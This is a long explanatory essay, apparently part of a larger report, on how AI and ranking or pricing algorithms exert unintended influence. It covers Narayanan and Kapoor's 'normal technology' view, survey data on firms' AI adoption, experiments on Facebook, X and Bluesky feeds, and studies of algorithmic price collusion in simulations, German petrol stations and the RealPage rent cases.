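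Different limits slow AI at each stage from development to widespread use. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, information that isn't available in time for an early warning. Failures like this make hospitals cautious. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because engineers could not safely let them learn from millions of crashes, as a chess program learns from lost games. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners saw large gains only when they redesigned their buildings and work around production lines.

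This argument doesn't assume that AI will stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis, because the main limits on AI's influence lie outside the software. Rapid adoption in consequential work, however, would count against the thesis.

### Capability without power

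Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (its ability to change its environment). They accept that capability will probably keep growing, but power need not grow with it. The supermarket's buying agent, for example, could become a brilliant negotiator and still need a manager's approval to spend more than £10,000. They think many people working on superintelligence assume that capable systems will gain power, and so concentrate on making the systems use it well, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather restrict that power.

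Most of the controls they have in mind come from ordinary engineering and computer security. The supermarket could give its agent access only to the accounts it needs, a principle known as least privilege. Auditors could test the agent before launch and periodically afterwards, and monitoring software could alert staff to unusual orders. A circuit breaker could halt all buying if spending passed a set limit, and the supermarket could favour contracts it can cancel.

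They agree with Critch that having a person approve every decision won't work. Either the person starts approving everything without checking it, or a less careful competitor wins the business. Instead, they expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them.

Competition might still push firms to drop these controls. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Among self-driving companies, Waymo had a strong safety culture and pulled ahead, whereas Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was a cause of this pattern, although their four companies, which also include Tesla, are a small sample. Where the harm from a firm's carelessness can fall on others, as it once did with American meatpackers and steamboat operators, they rely on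 regulation to make the firm bear the cost.

This is a good answer to the fear of one system escaping human control, but it only partly answers Kulveit and colleagues. Every agent in an economy could stay within its permissions while firms kept extending those permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor call full automation of larger tasks "an ever-present temptation" and expect the added risks to deter firms. Those risks should deter firms when mistakes cost them money. But if a supplier's agent gradually favoured automated customers because they paid more than human ones, the supplier would see no mistake to correct.

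### The harms they expect anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, but they expect AI to do serious damage in other ways. These include entrenched discrimination, heavy job losses in particular occupations, greater inequality, a declining free press and democratic backsliding. They think such harms are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, but compare them to the harsh conditions and political upheaval of the Industrial Revolution.

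In their account, these harms come from people and organisations using AI to pursue their own interests, which amplifies problems that society already has. An employer who uses AI to cut wages doesn't intend the rise in inequality that follows when thousands of employers do the same. Their account therefore leans towards the view that AI could reshape a society without anyone aiming to, but slowly.

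They don't claim to know which harms will come, either. They write in their guide that "AI psychosis" and other effects of flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while widely predicted AI manipulation of elections had not happened when they wrote in 2025. They conclude that governments should prepare to respond quickly to effects nobody foresaw.

### What firms report

Since September 2023, the US Census Bureau has asked firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks. It sends the survey every two weeks to about 200,000 businesses from a rotating sample of 1.2 million. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) gives the results up to late 2025, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the later ones.

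| What the Census Bureau asks about | Period | Firms answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services | September 2023 | 3.7% |
| AI in producing goods or services | Late 2025 | about 10% |
| AI in any business function | 3–16 November 2025 | 17.3% |
| AI in any business function | 21 September–4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 19 October–1 November 2026 | 25.0% |

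Figures are comparable only when the question is worded the same way. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the jump in November 2025 came when the Bureau broadened its question, which had previously left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. A year later, an executive order made the Bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The share of firms answering "do not know" then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to the International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, though nobody has established that the new name caused the rise.

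Under the "any business function" wording, adoption rose by 7.3 percentage points in 46 weeks. At that rate, half of US firms would be using AI by late 2029. That is fast compared with electricity, but the Bureau counts a firm that used a chatbot once in two weeks the same as one that depends on AI all day.

Firms have predicted their own AI adoption fairly well. In early 2025, about 9% expected to be using AI by the middle of the year, and a Federal Reserve (2026) note found that adoption in late June was in line with those plans. Around the start of 2026, firms' plans implied that 22% would be using AI within six months, and by late June 21.7% were.

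The average firm is small, however, and large firms use AI more. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) averaged the six surveys up to early October 2026 and put the rate at 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.3% among those with fewer than five. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weighted firms by their number of employees, which raised the rate for the winter of 2025–26 from 18% to 32%. But use was often shallow. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help people with tasks rather than to replace them.

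Other surveys find much higher adoption. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. The surveys agree much more closely on AI's effects. In the Census survey, 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed their total employment over six months. Nine in ten of the executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, although they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut jobs by 0.7% over the next three.

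Delegation to AI agents is growing mainly in the biggest companies. Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* reports that in McKinsey's 2026 survey, 40% of respondents from companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The figure stayed at 22% among smaller companies. Only 37% of all respondents reported that AI had increased earnings before interest and taxes.

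These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor on jobs and productivity. They are less informative about the influence of AI agents, which depends on how many transactions the agents control. A few large companies could account for many of those transactions. A chain that lets an AI agent choose all its suppliers might change a whole farming region without changing its own headcount.

### Advice needs no reorganisation

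Before a supermarket can let an agent buy its stock, it has to connect the agent to its accounts, set spending limits and decide who is responsible for a bad order. Its suppliers may have to change their systems too. But an employee who wants advice on which supplier to choose can ask a chatbot. She still makes the decision, and the firm may not know she asked.

This helps explain why AI use is more common among individuals than firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of Americans surveyed in November 2025 said they used generative AI for work, while about 18% of firms reported using AI at the end of that year. A worker who uses a chatbot for work counts in the first figure even if her employer has no plans for AI. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function.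 Some of the firms where workers used AI had not formally adopted it.

A Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had completed its training programme shows the same pattern, though these owners aren't typical. Of those using AI, 86% relied on standalone chatbots and only 18% used agents, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*. The share using AI for financial analysis and business planning, which inform decisions about how to run the business, rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Yet 74% of the owners using AI had no formal policy on how employees should use it.

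Narayanan and Kapoor object that having access to AI is different from using it. Their guide reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Even the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

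Hours of use are a sensible measure of how much work AI does, but a poor guide to its influence on people. It takes a minute to ask whether to accept a job or sack an employee, and the answer may matter for years. But the person may also ignore the answer, so widespread use does not establish that AI has much influence.

Slow business adoption therefore limits agentic influence more than advisory influence. It hardly limits the influence of social media feeds, because hundreds of millions of people were already using them when Facebook changed its ranking in 2018. Narayanan and Kapoor also limit the argument's scope in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). It responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their view of the labour market but not of AI's dangers. They explain that slow diffusion was never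 their defence against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. Someone asking AI for advice doesn't have to reorganise a company first either.

### When correction works

Slow change helps only if people use the time to correct problems. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a long record of societies making dangerous technologies safer, from food processing to aviation, and to the trading safeguards introduced after the stock market's 2010 "flash crash". Such corrections needed a harm that people could see, a cause they could identify and someone with the ability and a reason to act. A car crash usually meets the first two conditions within hours, but in the early decades of the car, few people thought safety was the manufacturer's responsibility.

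Narayanan and Kapoor treat social media as a case where correction has gone badly. Companies neglected safety, competition from TikTok pushed them to rely more on recommendations, and regulators were slow. They argue that the main difference from transport is that social harms are extremely hard to attribute to a feed, and the research is still contested, with some experiments finding no effect on users' politics. That uncertainty could also mean that feeds do less harm than people think, which would leave less to correct.

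Unintended influence often fails the first condition as well. A reader can't see the feed she would have had under a different ranking. She may notice if the news as a whole becomes more divisive, but she can't tell from any single headline. Changes in what people want are even harder to see, because the people affected may be pleased with them. Sharma and colleagues' finding about chatbot ratings suggests that satisfaction surveys could miss the problem or even count it as a success.

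When many firms use similar software, the second condition becomes harder to meet too. Researchers can compare towns with and without a new factory, but they would struggle to find a comparable society without recommendation feeds. Facebook's staff, who had data that outsiders lacked, traced the trouble to the 2018 ranking change. But the company lacked a reason to act because it expected a fix to reduce engagement.

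Narayanan and Kapoor favor a policy of resilience, which partly avoids this difficulty. It means strengthening society's ability to withstand and adapt to harm from any source. A government can support journalism, for example, without first establishing how much of its decline is due to AI, and they suggest taxing AI companies to fund this support. They also want better monitoring of how people use AI, which would make harms easier to see and trace.

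Someone still has to pass the taxes and fund the monitoring, however. In the 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that resilience needs many agencies to work together, and that the US government is not good at this after decades of accumulating procedures and opportunities to block decisions. They see that as a reason to improve ordinary policymaking rather than give the government emergency powers over AI. When they wrote, they had not yet seen concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which their opponents also support.

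## Do feeds ranked for engagement change politics?

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that researchers still disagree about what social media feeds do to politics, partly because the evidence is of two very different kinds. Facebook's internal documents record how politicians and publishers said they were responding to the feed. In most experiments, researchers instead change individual users' feeds and then ask about their opinions.

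### The 2018 Facebook change

Mark Zuckerberg presented the "meaningful social interactions" change of January 2018 as a sacrifice. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends, and he predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook. The new formula favoured posts likely to provoke interaction. Hagey and Horwitz report that a reaction emoji, or a reshare without text, earned five times as many points as a like. The reaction emojis included an angry face.

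The change did some of what Zuckerberg had promised. People spent less time on the platform, and they found posts from close contacts more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But a quarrel in the comments earned as many points as a friendly conversation. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained about the success of a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 16,000 comments. In many of them, people attacked BuzzFeed for publishing the post or argued with one another about race. BuzzFeed's articles about animals and self-care did much worse.

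Facebook's researchers blamed reshares in particular, because misinformation and violent content were unusually common among them. They also identified a signal called "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions), which moved a post up a user's feed if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would share it or comment on it, including to argue.

In April 2019, Facebook staff reported what European political parties had told them. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had taken its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they tried not to attack their opponents, but "ultimately 'you use what works.'" Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform. If they were telling the truth, the ranking affected the choices available to every voter, including those who never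 used Facebook.

In early tests, weakening downstream MSI reduced the spread of false content about civic and health topics. Facebook adopted this fix for those topics in 2020, but Zuckerberg declined to apply it more widely. Facebook also gradually lowered the value of an angry-face reaction from five points to zero by October 2020, according to a Washington Post report republished by Stars and Stripes. The far-right Polish party Confederation, whose posts often did well, said a year later that it hadn't noticed much difference.

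### Facebook's defence

*Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a 2021 Facebook memo to staff, said that research on well-being had driven the change. It admitted that users had become more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. But it argued that polarisation in the US began rising decades before social media existed and had fallen in several countries where many people use social media. Polarising content also spreads through messaging apps that don't rank anything.

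This is a good argument against the view that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation, but it doesn't refute the Polish party's claim. A ranking change could make one country's campaigns nastier without being the main cause of polarisation anywhere.

The internal evidence is testimony, which is a better reason for caution. Politicians may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own tactics, and BuzzFeed's business depended on the feed. Nobody compared these parties with similar ones that the change had not affected. One widely quoted figure, a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, covers the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, so that dispute could explain the rise.

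Dominik Batorski, who co-founded the analytics firm Sotrender, checked the Polish story against public data. Negative posts seemed to spread more easily after 2018, but the opposition party Civic Platform had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the main page of the governing Law and Justice party became more positive after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the parties' online fighting happens elsewhere. His data therefore give more support to the claim that Facebook rewarded negativity than to the claim that the main parties responded to it.

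If the parties' accounts are accurate, the unintended influence of the 2018 change reached political parties as well as publishers.

### Switching the ranking off at Meta

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a much more rigorous test, which academics ran with Meta, Facebook's parent company, around the 2020 US election. They gave a randomly chosen group of volunteers chronological feeds, which show the newest posts first, and left the others with the usual ranked feeds. The experiment lasted three months and included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

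The Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) reports that on Facebook, the volunteers' chronological feeds contained 43% less uncivil content than ranked feeds, but 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources. Volunteers with chronological feeds also used the platforms less. They spent 37% more time on them each day than the average active US user, while those with ranked feeds spent 73% more.

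Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on the volunteers' affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party), issue polarisation or political knowledge. With so many participants, a large average effect would probably have shown up.

Another experiment in the same project tested resharing, the feature that Facebook's own researchers had blamed. Removing reshared posts from volunteers' feeds more than halved the share of political news and cut content from untrustworthy sources by 31%. Polarisation again didn't change significantly, and the volunteers ended up knowing less about the news. Showing people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources also had no measurable effect on their attitudes.

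Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, the academics who led the project, said they didn't know why opinions had stayed the same. Perhaps a few months was too short, or people were getting political information elsewhere. People had also been using the platforms for years, so any effect might already have happened.

### The emergency measures

Meta also altered the comparison group's ranked feed while the experiment was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. According to Facebook's memo, one of its emergency measures restricted live videos that its software flagged as possibly about the election.

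Using a separate set of Meta data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of views going to untrustworthy news outlets fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess and colleagues had found 41% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, which is the 69% gap above expressed relative to the chronological feed. Much of that gap may therefore have come from the emergency measures rather than from Facebook's normal ranking.

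The two figures aren't directly comparable. Bagchi and colleagues rated news outlets on factual accuracy, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with at least two reports against them. The two periods also match only roughly, and neither the dates nor the effects of most of the 63 changes have been made public.

The emergency measures cast less doubt on the finding about opinions, because even with them in force, the ranked feed contained far more incivility than the chronological one, and people's attitudes still didn't differ between the two groups. But the ranking was unusually cautious during the experiment, so the results can't show how Facebook's ranking affects voters in an ordinary year.

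Researchers still disagree about the collaboration with Meta. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* says that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (González-Bailón and Lazer, 2025) rejects the charge that academics on such projects let Meta control how they coded their variables. A newer paper from the project had 30 authors, 12 of whom were current or former Meta employees, according to University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text, but all the measurements relied on the company's systems.

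### Switching the ranking on at X

In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov. They paid each participant to use one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 people completed the study.

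Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one, so Gauthier and colleagues could test the effects of both switching the ranking on and switching it off. The table compares people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and kept it. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
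|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These effects are small, since a shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. But they are noticeable given that people only used a different tab in an app for seven weeks. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the ranked feed rejected the criminal investigations into Donald Trump on every ground the survey offered, compared with 20% of those who didn't switch.

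People became more conservative on particular issues, but not more Republican or more hostile to the other party. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty is harder to change in a few weeks than an opinion about current events. The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

### Why switching it off did not undo the effect

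The ranked feed on X shows users posts from accounts they don't follow. Some users start following those accounts, so they still see the accounts' posts if they return to the chronological feed.

Gauthier and colleagues found evidence of this. People who switched the ranking on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. As a result, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who kept the chronological setting throughout. People who switched the ranking off didn't significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

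This may explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect on opinions. They tested only the effect of leaving a ranked feed, after years in which the ranking could have influenced whom users followed. People who quit a platform also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow there, and Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation.

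The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully establish it. Gauthier and colleagues inferred that the effect would last by combining results from two different groups, because nobody in the study switched the ranking on and then off again. The group that started on the chronological feed was fairly small, at about 1,200 people, including those who stayed on it for comparison. Its members had chosen that feed, since X used the ranked one by default, and they were somewhat older and better educated than the others. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but people who like to control what they read might still react differently to a feed that takes some of that control away.

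If the explanation is right, the ranking is easy to turn off but its effects are much harder to undo. To get her old feed back, a user would have to remember which accounts she had followed because of the ranking.

### Engagement or the owner's choices

The shift on X counts as unintended influence only if nobody at the company wanted it. It may have been a by-product of ranking for engagement, if conservative posts attracted more of it, but Elon Musk or his engineers may also have adjusted the ranking to favour conservatives. Musk, who bought the platform in 2022, endorsed Trump in July 2024, about a year after the experiment.

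Some of the evidence suggests that the feed was ranking for engagement. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The ranking promoted both liberal and conservative activists, and mostly showed users activists from their own side. Gauthier and colleagues also cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content before Musk bought the company.

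Overall, the ranked feed tilted modestly toward conservative posts, which made up 34% of its political posts, compared with 31% in the chronological feed. The share of posts from news organisations changed much more, falling from 27% to 11%. People may interact less with news, or the company may have decided to demote it, and the data don't show which explanation is right. Gauthier and colleagues say that their results depend on the owner's preferences, and that X could have altered the ranking during the study without their knowledge.

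Other studies show more clearly what ranking for engagement promotes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 users in February 2023: the first ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown them and the ten newest from accounts they followed. The users answered questions about every tweet. The ranked tweets expressed much more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and were more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 each). They also made users feel worse about the other side (0.17).

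Milli and colleagues expected the ranked tweets to make people happier, because companies test which rankings bring users back. People did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. They didn't prefer the political tweets that the ranking chose for them, so engagement was a poor proxy for what these users said they wanted to read about politics.

Milli and colleagues simulated an alternative feed made up of the tweets users said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but may have shown people more posts they already agreed with.

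This audit also took place after Musk bought the company, so his choices could have affected the results. An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network, avoids that problem because the researchers built the feeds themselves. The social psychologist William Brady and his colleagues assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for two months around the 2024 election. The Institute for Policy Research's *A Detox for Social Media* reports that the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with a chronological feed. The engagement-based feed also made people worse at judging social norms. A third feed, which limited the influence of a few extreme users, exposed people to less outrage and political content without making the platform less enjoyable.

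No owner wanted more outrage on these feeds, so engagement ranking can promote it without anyone's political preferences being involved. But outrage is different from a shift to the right, so this may not explain why X's feed leaned conservative. To find out, researchers would need to know whether X ranked conservative posts above liberal ones that were equally likely to attract engagement, and only the company has the data to check.

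### Does hostile content change people?

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, tested the effects of hostile posts directly. They built a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they loaded, and ran it with 1,256 US users before the 2024 election. They used a language model to check for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and counted a political post as hostile if it expressed at least four. About a tenth of the posts in people's feeds met this threshold.

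The study lasted ten days, and the researchers left the feeds unchanged for the first three. In one experiment they then moved hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced the number people saw by 91%. In the other they added extra hostile posts, which increased the number people saw by 23%. Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party before and after, on a scale from 0 degrees (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

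People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up about 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more ended up about 2.5 degrees colder. Short surveys within the feed also found that hostile posts made people angrier and sadder, but the final survey detected no lasting effect on emotions.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth to about three years of the recent rise in American polarisation. This comparison may make the changes sound larger than they are. The three-year trend was a lasting change across a whole country, whereas the researchers took their final measurement the day after the experiment ended, and nobody knows how long the change lasted. The participants were also partisans who saw a fair amount of politics on X.

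An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain saw the result as directly challenging the findings of Guess and colleagues. The two can be reconciled, because a chronological feed changes many things at once. On Facebook, it reduced incivility but increased both political content and untrustworthy content, and these changes might have offset one another. Offsetting changes could also explain why X's own ranking had no detectable effect on affective polarisation in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment.

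Piccardi and colleagues changed the feeds on purpose, so their experiment is not a case of unintended influence. It shows that a ranking could make people more hostile if it happened to promote hostile posts. It is less clear from their data whether ranking for engagement promotes such posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. A feed that promoted politics in general would still show people more hostility, because about a third of the political posts were hostile.

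The researchers also found no significant loss of engagement when they demoted hostile posts, which suggests that platforms could realistically do the same. But people reshared 0.46% of posts when their feeds had fewer hostile ones, compared with 0.74% when their feeds were unchanged. The difference could be due to chance, but a company worried about engagement, as Facebook was in 2020, would probably want a larger test before acting on the result.

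### What experiments on individuals leave out

All of these experiments compare people who see different feeds but live in the same society. If the ranking has changed what parties and newspapers publish, that change affects both groups, so comparing them can't detect it.

Suppose a party would normally post equal numbers of positive and negative messages. After a platform starts ranking for engagement, the party makes 80% of its posts negative. The ranking also shows the negative posts more often, so they make up 90% of what users see from the party. Researchers then give a few thousand users a chronological feed, in which 80% of the party's posts are negative. The experiment would find that the ranking increased negativity by 10 percentage points. But without the ranking, only 50% of the party's posts in users' feeds would have been negative, so the ranking's full effect is 40 points. The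 experiment misses the 30 points that come from the party's change of strategy.

The experiment gave the party no reason to change its posts back. Facebook had nearly three billion users around that time, and a campaign manager wouldn't have rewritten her posts for the few thousand volunteers on a chronological feed, whom she might not even have known about. The Meta experiments and the Polish party's testimony could therefore both be accurate.

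Publishers also had good reasons to respond. Hagey and Horwitz report that BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% and Breitbart's by 46% in the first half of 2018, compared with the previous six months. Shen's headline study is stronger evidence of such a response than the parties' accounts, because it used print headlines as a comparison.

The effect on a whole society could also be smaller than an experiment suggests. If X demoted hostile posts for everyone, activists would probably learn to write attacks that its language model didn't detect, and the 2-degree improvement might shrink. A party that turned negative could put off moderate voters and lose more than it gained. Confederation, which credits Facebook with about 70% of its success, won only 7% of the vote in 2019, a year after the ranking change.

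## Do pricing, trading and purchasing algorithms change markets?

A pricing or trading program usually makes the decision itself, so its influence is agentic. Politicians, by contrast, can still decide what to post when they dislike what a social media feed rewards. The program's effects should also be easier to observe than the feed's, because markets record prices in great detail, although firms rarely disclose which software set them.

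Pricing algorithms were already common a decade ago. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of sellers had automated their pricing by 2015. Calvano and colleagues wanted to know whether such algorithms could learn to keep prices high without being instructed to.

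### How two programs learn not to compete

Economists say firms collude when they keep prices above the competitive level by punishing any firm that undercuts the others. Competition law typically targets explicit agreements to do this. Tacit collusion, in which firms reach the same result without communicating, is usually much harder to prosecute.

Calvano and colleagues simulated two firms that sold similar products. Each firm set its price with a program that used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Krueger and colleagues tested. Each program's reward was its own firm's profit. The programs couldn't send messages and started with no information about the market.

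In every round, the two programs each choose one of 15 prices at the same time. Before choosing, each receives the two prices from the previous round, so there are 225 possible situations. For each situation, the program keeps an estimate of how much profit each of the 15 prices would bring, now and later. At first it chooses at random, but it increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate.

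After each round, the program updates the estimate for the price it has just charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

Here α is the weight the program gives to new information, and δ is the weight it gives to profit one round later relative to profit now. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and the program estimates the value of a price cut at 100. It cuts its price and earns 8. After the cut, its rival usually charges a low price too, so the program's highest estimate for any price in the next round is only 80. Its new estimate for the price cut is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (8 + 0.95 × 80), or 97.6. If the estimate keeps falling like this over many rounds, the program may stop trying the price cut.

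Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome as

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π is the average profit per firm once the programs have settled down, πᴺ is the profit under ordinary competition, and πᴹ is the profit if the firms priced like a single monopoly. If competing firms would earn 100 each and perfectly colluding firms 200, a Δ of 0.85 means that each earns 185. Across a wide range of learning settings, Δ was between 0.70 and 0.90, and it was 0.85 in the case they studied most closely.

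To check whether prices were high because the programs had failed to learn how to compete, the researchers waited until the programs had settled and then forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and both then raised their prices gradually, usually returning to the old level after five to seven rounds. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, the undercut program dropped to about 1.54, whether its rival's cut had been large or small. The program forced to cut its price lost profit in more than 95% of cases, and its profits fell by 3 to 4% on average.

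After the researchers imposed a small price cut, both programs charged even less than the imposed price. This further drop makes sense as part of a punishment, but not as a simple drift back to their usual prices.

The programs also priced almost competitively when punishment could not work. Δ was small when they had no memory of earlier prices and so could not respond to a price cut. When profits from later rounds were given little weight (δ = 0.35), Δ fell to 0.16, and most of that could have come from limiting the programs to 15 prices.

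A firm that installs a pricing program wants more profit and gets it. The high price still counts as unintended influence if nobody sought to end competition. But it is not a side effect, because the programs learn to avoid price wars as a means to profit.

### Eight years of learning

With settings in the middle of the range, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle. A shop that changed its prices every five minutes would take about eight years to complete that many. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge this problem and chose a slow method partly because it is simple to analyse. They point out that profits started to rise long before the programs finished learning, and that a firm could train its program in a simulation before using it.

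But training in advance helps less than it might seem. When the researchers paired programs that had each learned with a different partner, Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then rose almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original time.

The simulated market is also very simple. With three firms Δ was 0.64, and with four it was 0.56. When one firm entered and left the market at random, Δ fell below 0.60 and punishments became mild. The researchers tested these complications separately, but a real market would combine them. They also left out lasting changes in one firm's costs. In a real market, a program may be unable to tell whether a rival cut its price to break from collusion or because it found a cheaper supplier, so it is less clear that punishing the cut would be profitable.

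A price above the competitive level isn't necessarily higher than people would have charged. Calvano and colleagues did not directly compare algorithms with human sellers. Normann and colleagues did, and in their experiment, delegating pricing to an algorithm lowered prices.

### German petrol stations

Real firms have adopted pricing software too, but outsiders seldom know which ones. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, addressed this problem for German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. They had detailed price data from a public body, the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels (Clark and Ershov, 2023, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*).

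They looked for structural breaks, which are sudden and lasting changes in how a station set its prices. For example, from one week to the next, a station might start changing its prices much more often. If several habits associated with pricing software changed at about the same time, the station had probably adopted the software. Most of the breaks occurred around the time the software became widely available, which supports this interpretation.

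Comparing adopters with other stations could still mislead. A station might buy the software because a new competitor has opened nearby, and the competitor, not the software, would be reducing its margins. The study therefore used decisions made at brand headquarters. When a brand adopts the software, each of its stations becomes more likely to get it, regardless of local conditions. This method works only if the brand did not make another change at the same time that also affected margins.

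In a 2020 working paper from this research, Assad reports that adoption raised margins by 9%, but only where a station had competitors. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted, and rose by 28% if both did. We would expect this pattern if the programs had learned to avoid competing with each other. If the software only helped stations predict demand, a station with no competitors should also have gained, and a lone adopter in a pair probably should have too.

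A 28% rise in the margin is a much smaller rise in the price. If a litre sold for €1.40 and the station kept 8 cents, the increase would be a little over 2 cents, or 1.6% of the price. Few drivers would notice that, although it adds up to a lot of money across a whole country.

The study couldn't observe the software, so it doesn't show that the stations' programs punish price cuts as the simulated ones do. It is still better evidence about real markets than any simulation, because it compares real stations and finds gains only where stations had competitors.

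### RealPage and the rent cases

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department alleged that the software relied on confidential information that competing landlords had shared, and that it had features designed to limit rent decreases and align competitors' prices. The department also alleged that competing property managers exchanged sensitive information at meetings RealPage hosted.

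RealPage's tool is a boundary case for unintended influence. Calvano and colleagues' programs learned to charge high prices on their own, with no private channel between them, whereas people designed RealPage's tool and sold it to competing landlords. If the allegations are true, somebody wanted rents to fall less than they otherwise would have, so the effect was at least partly intended. An individual landlord may still have wanted only a good estimate of the market rent. The software also only advised landlords, at least formally, because they could reject its recommendations.

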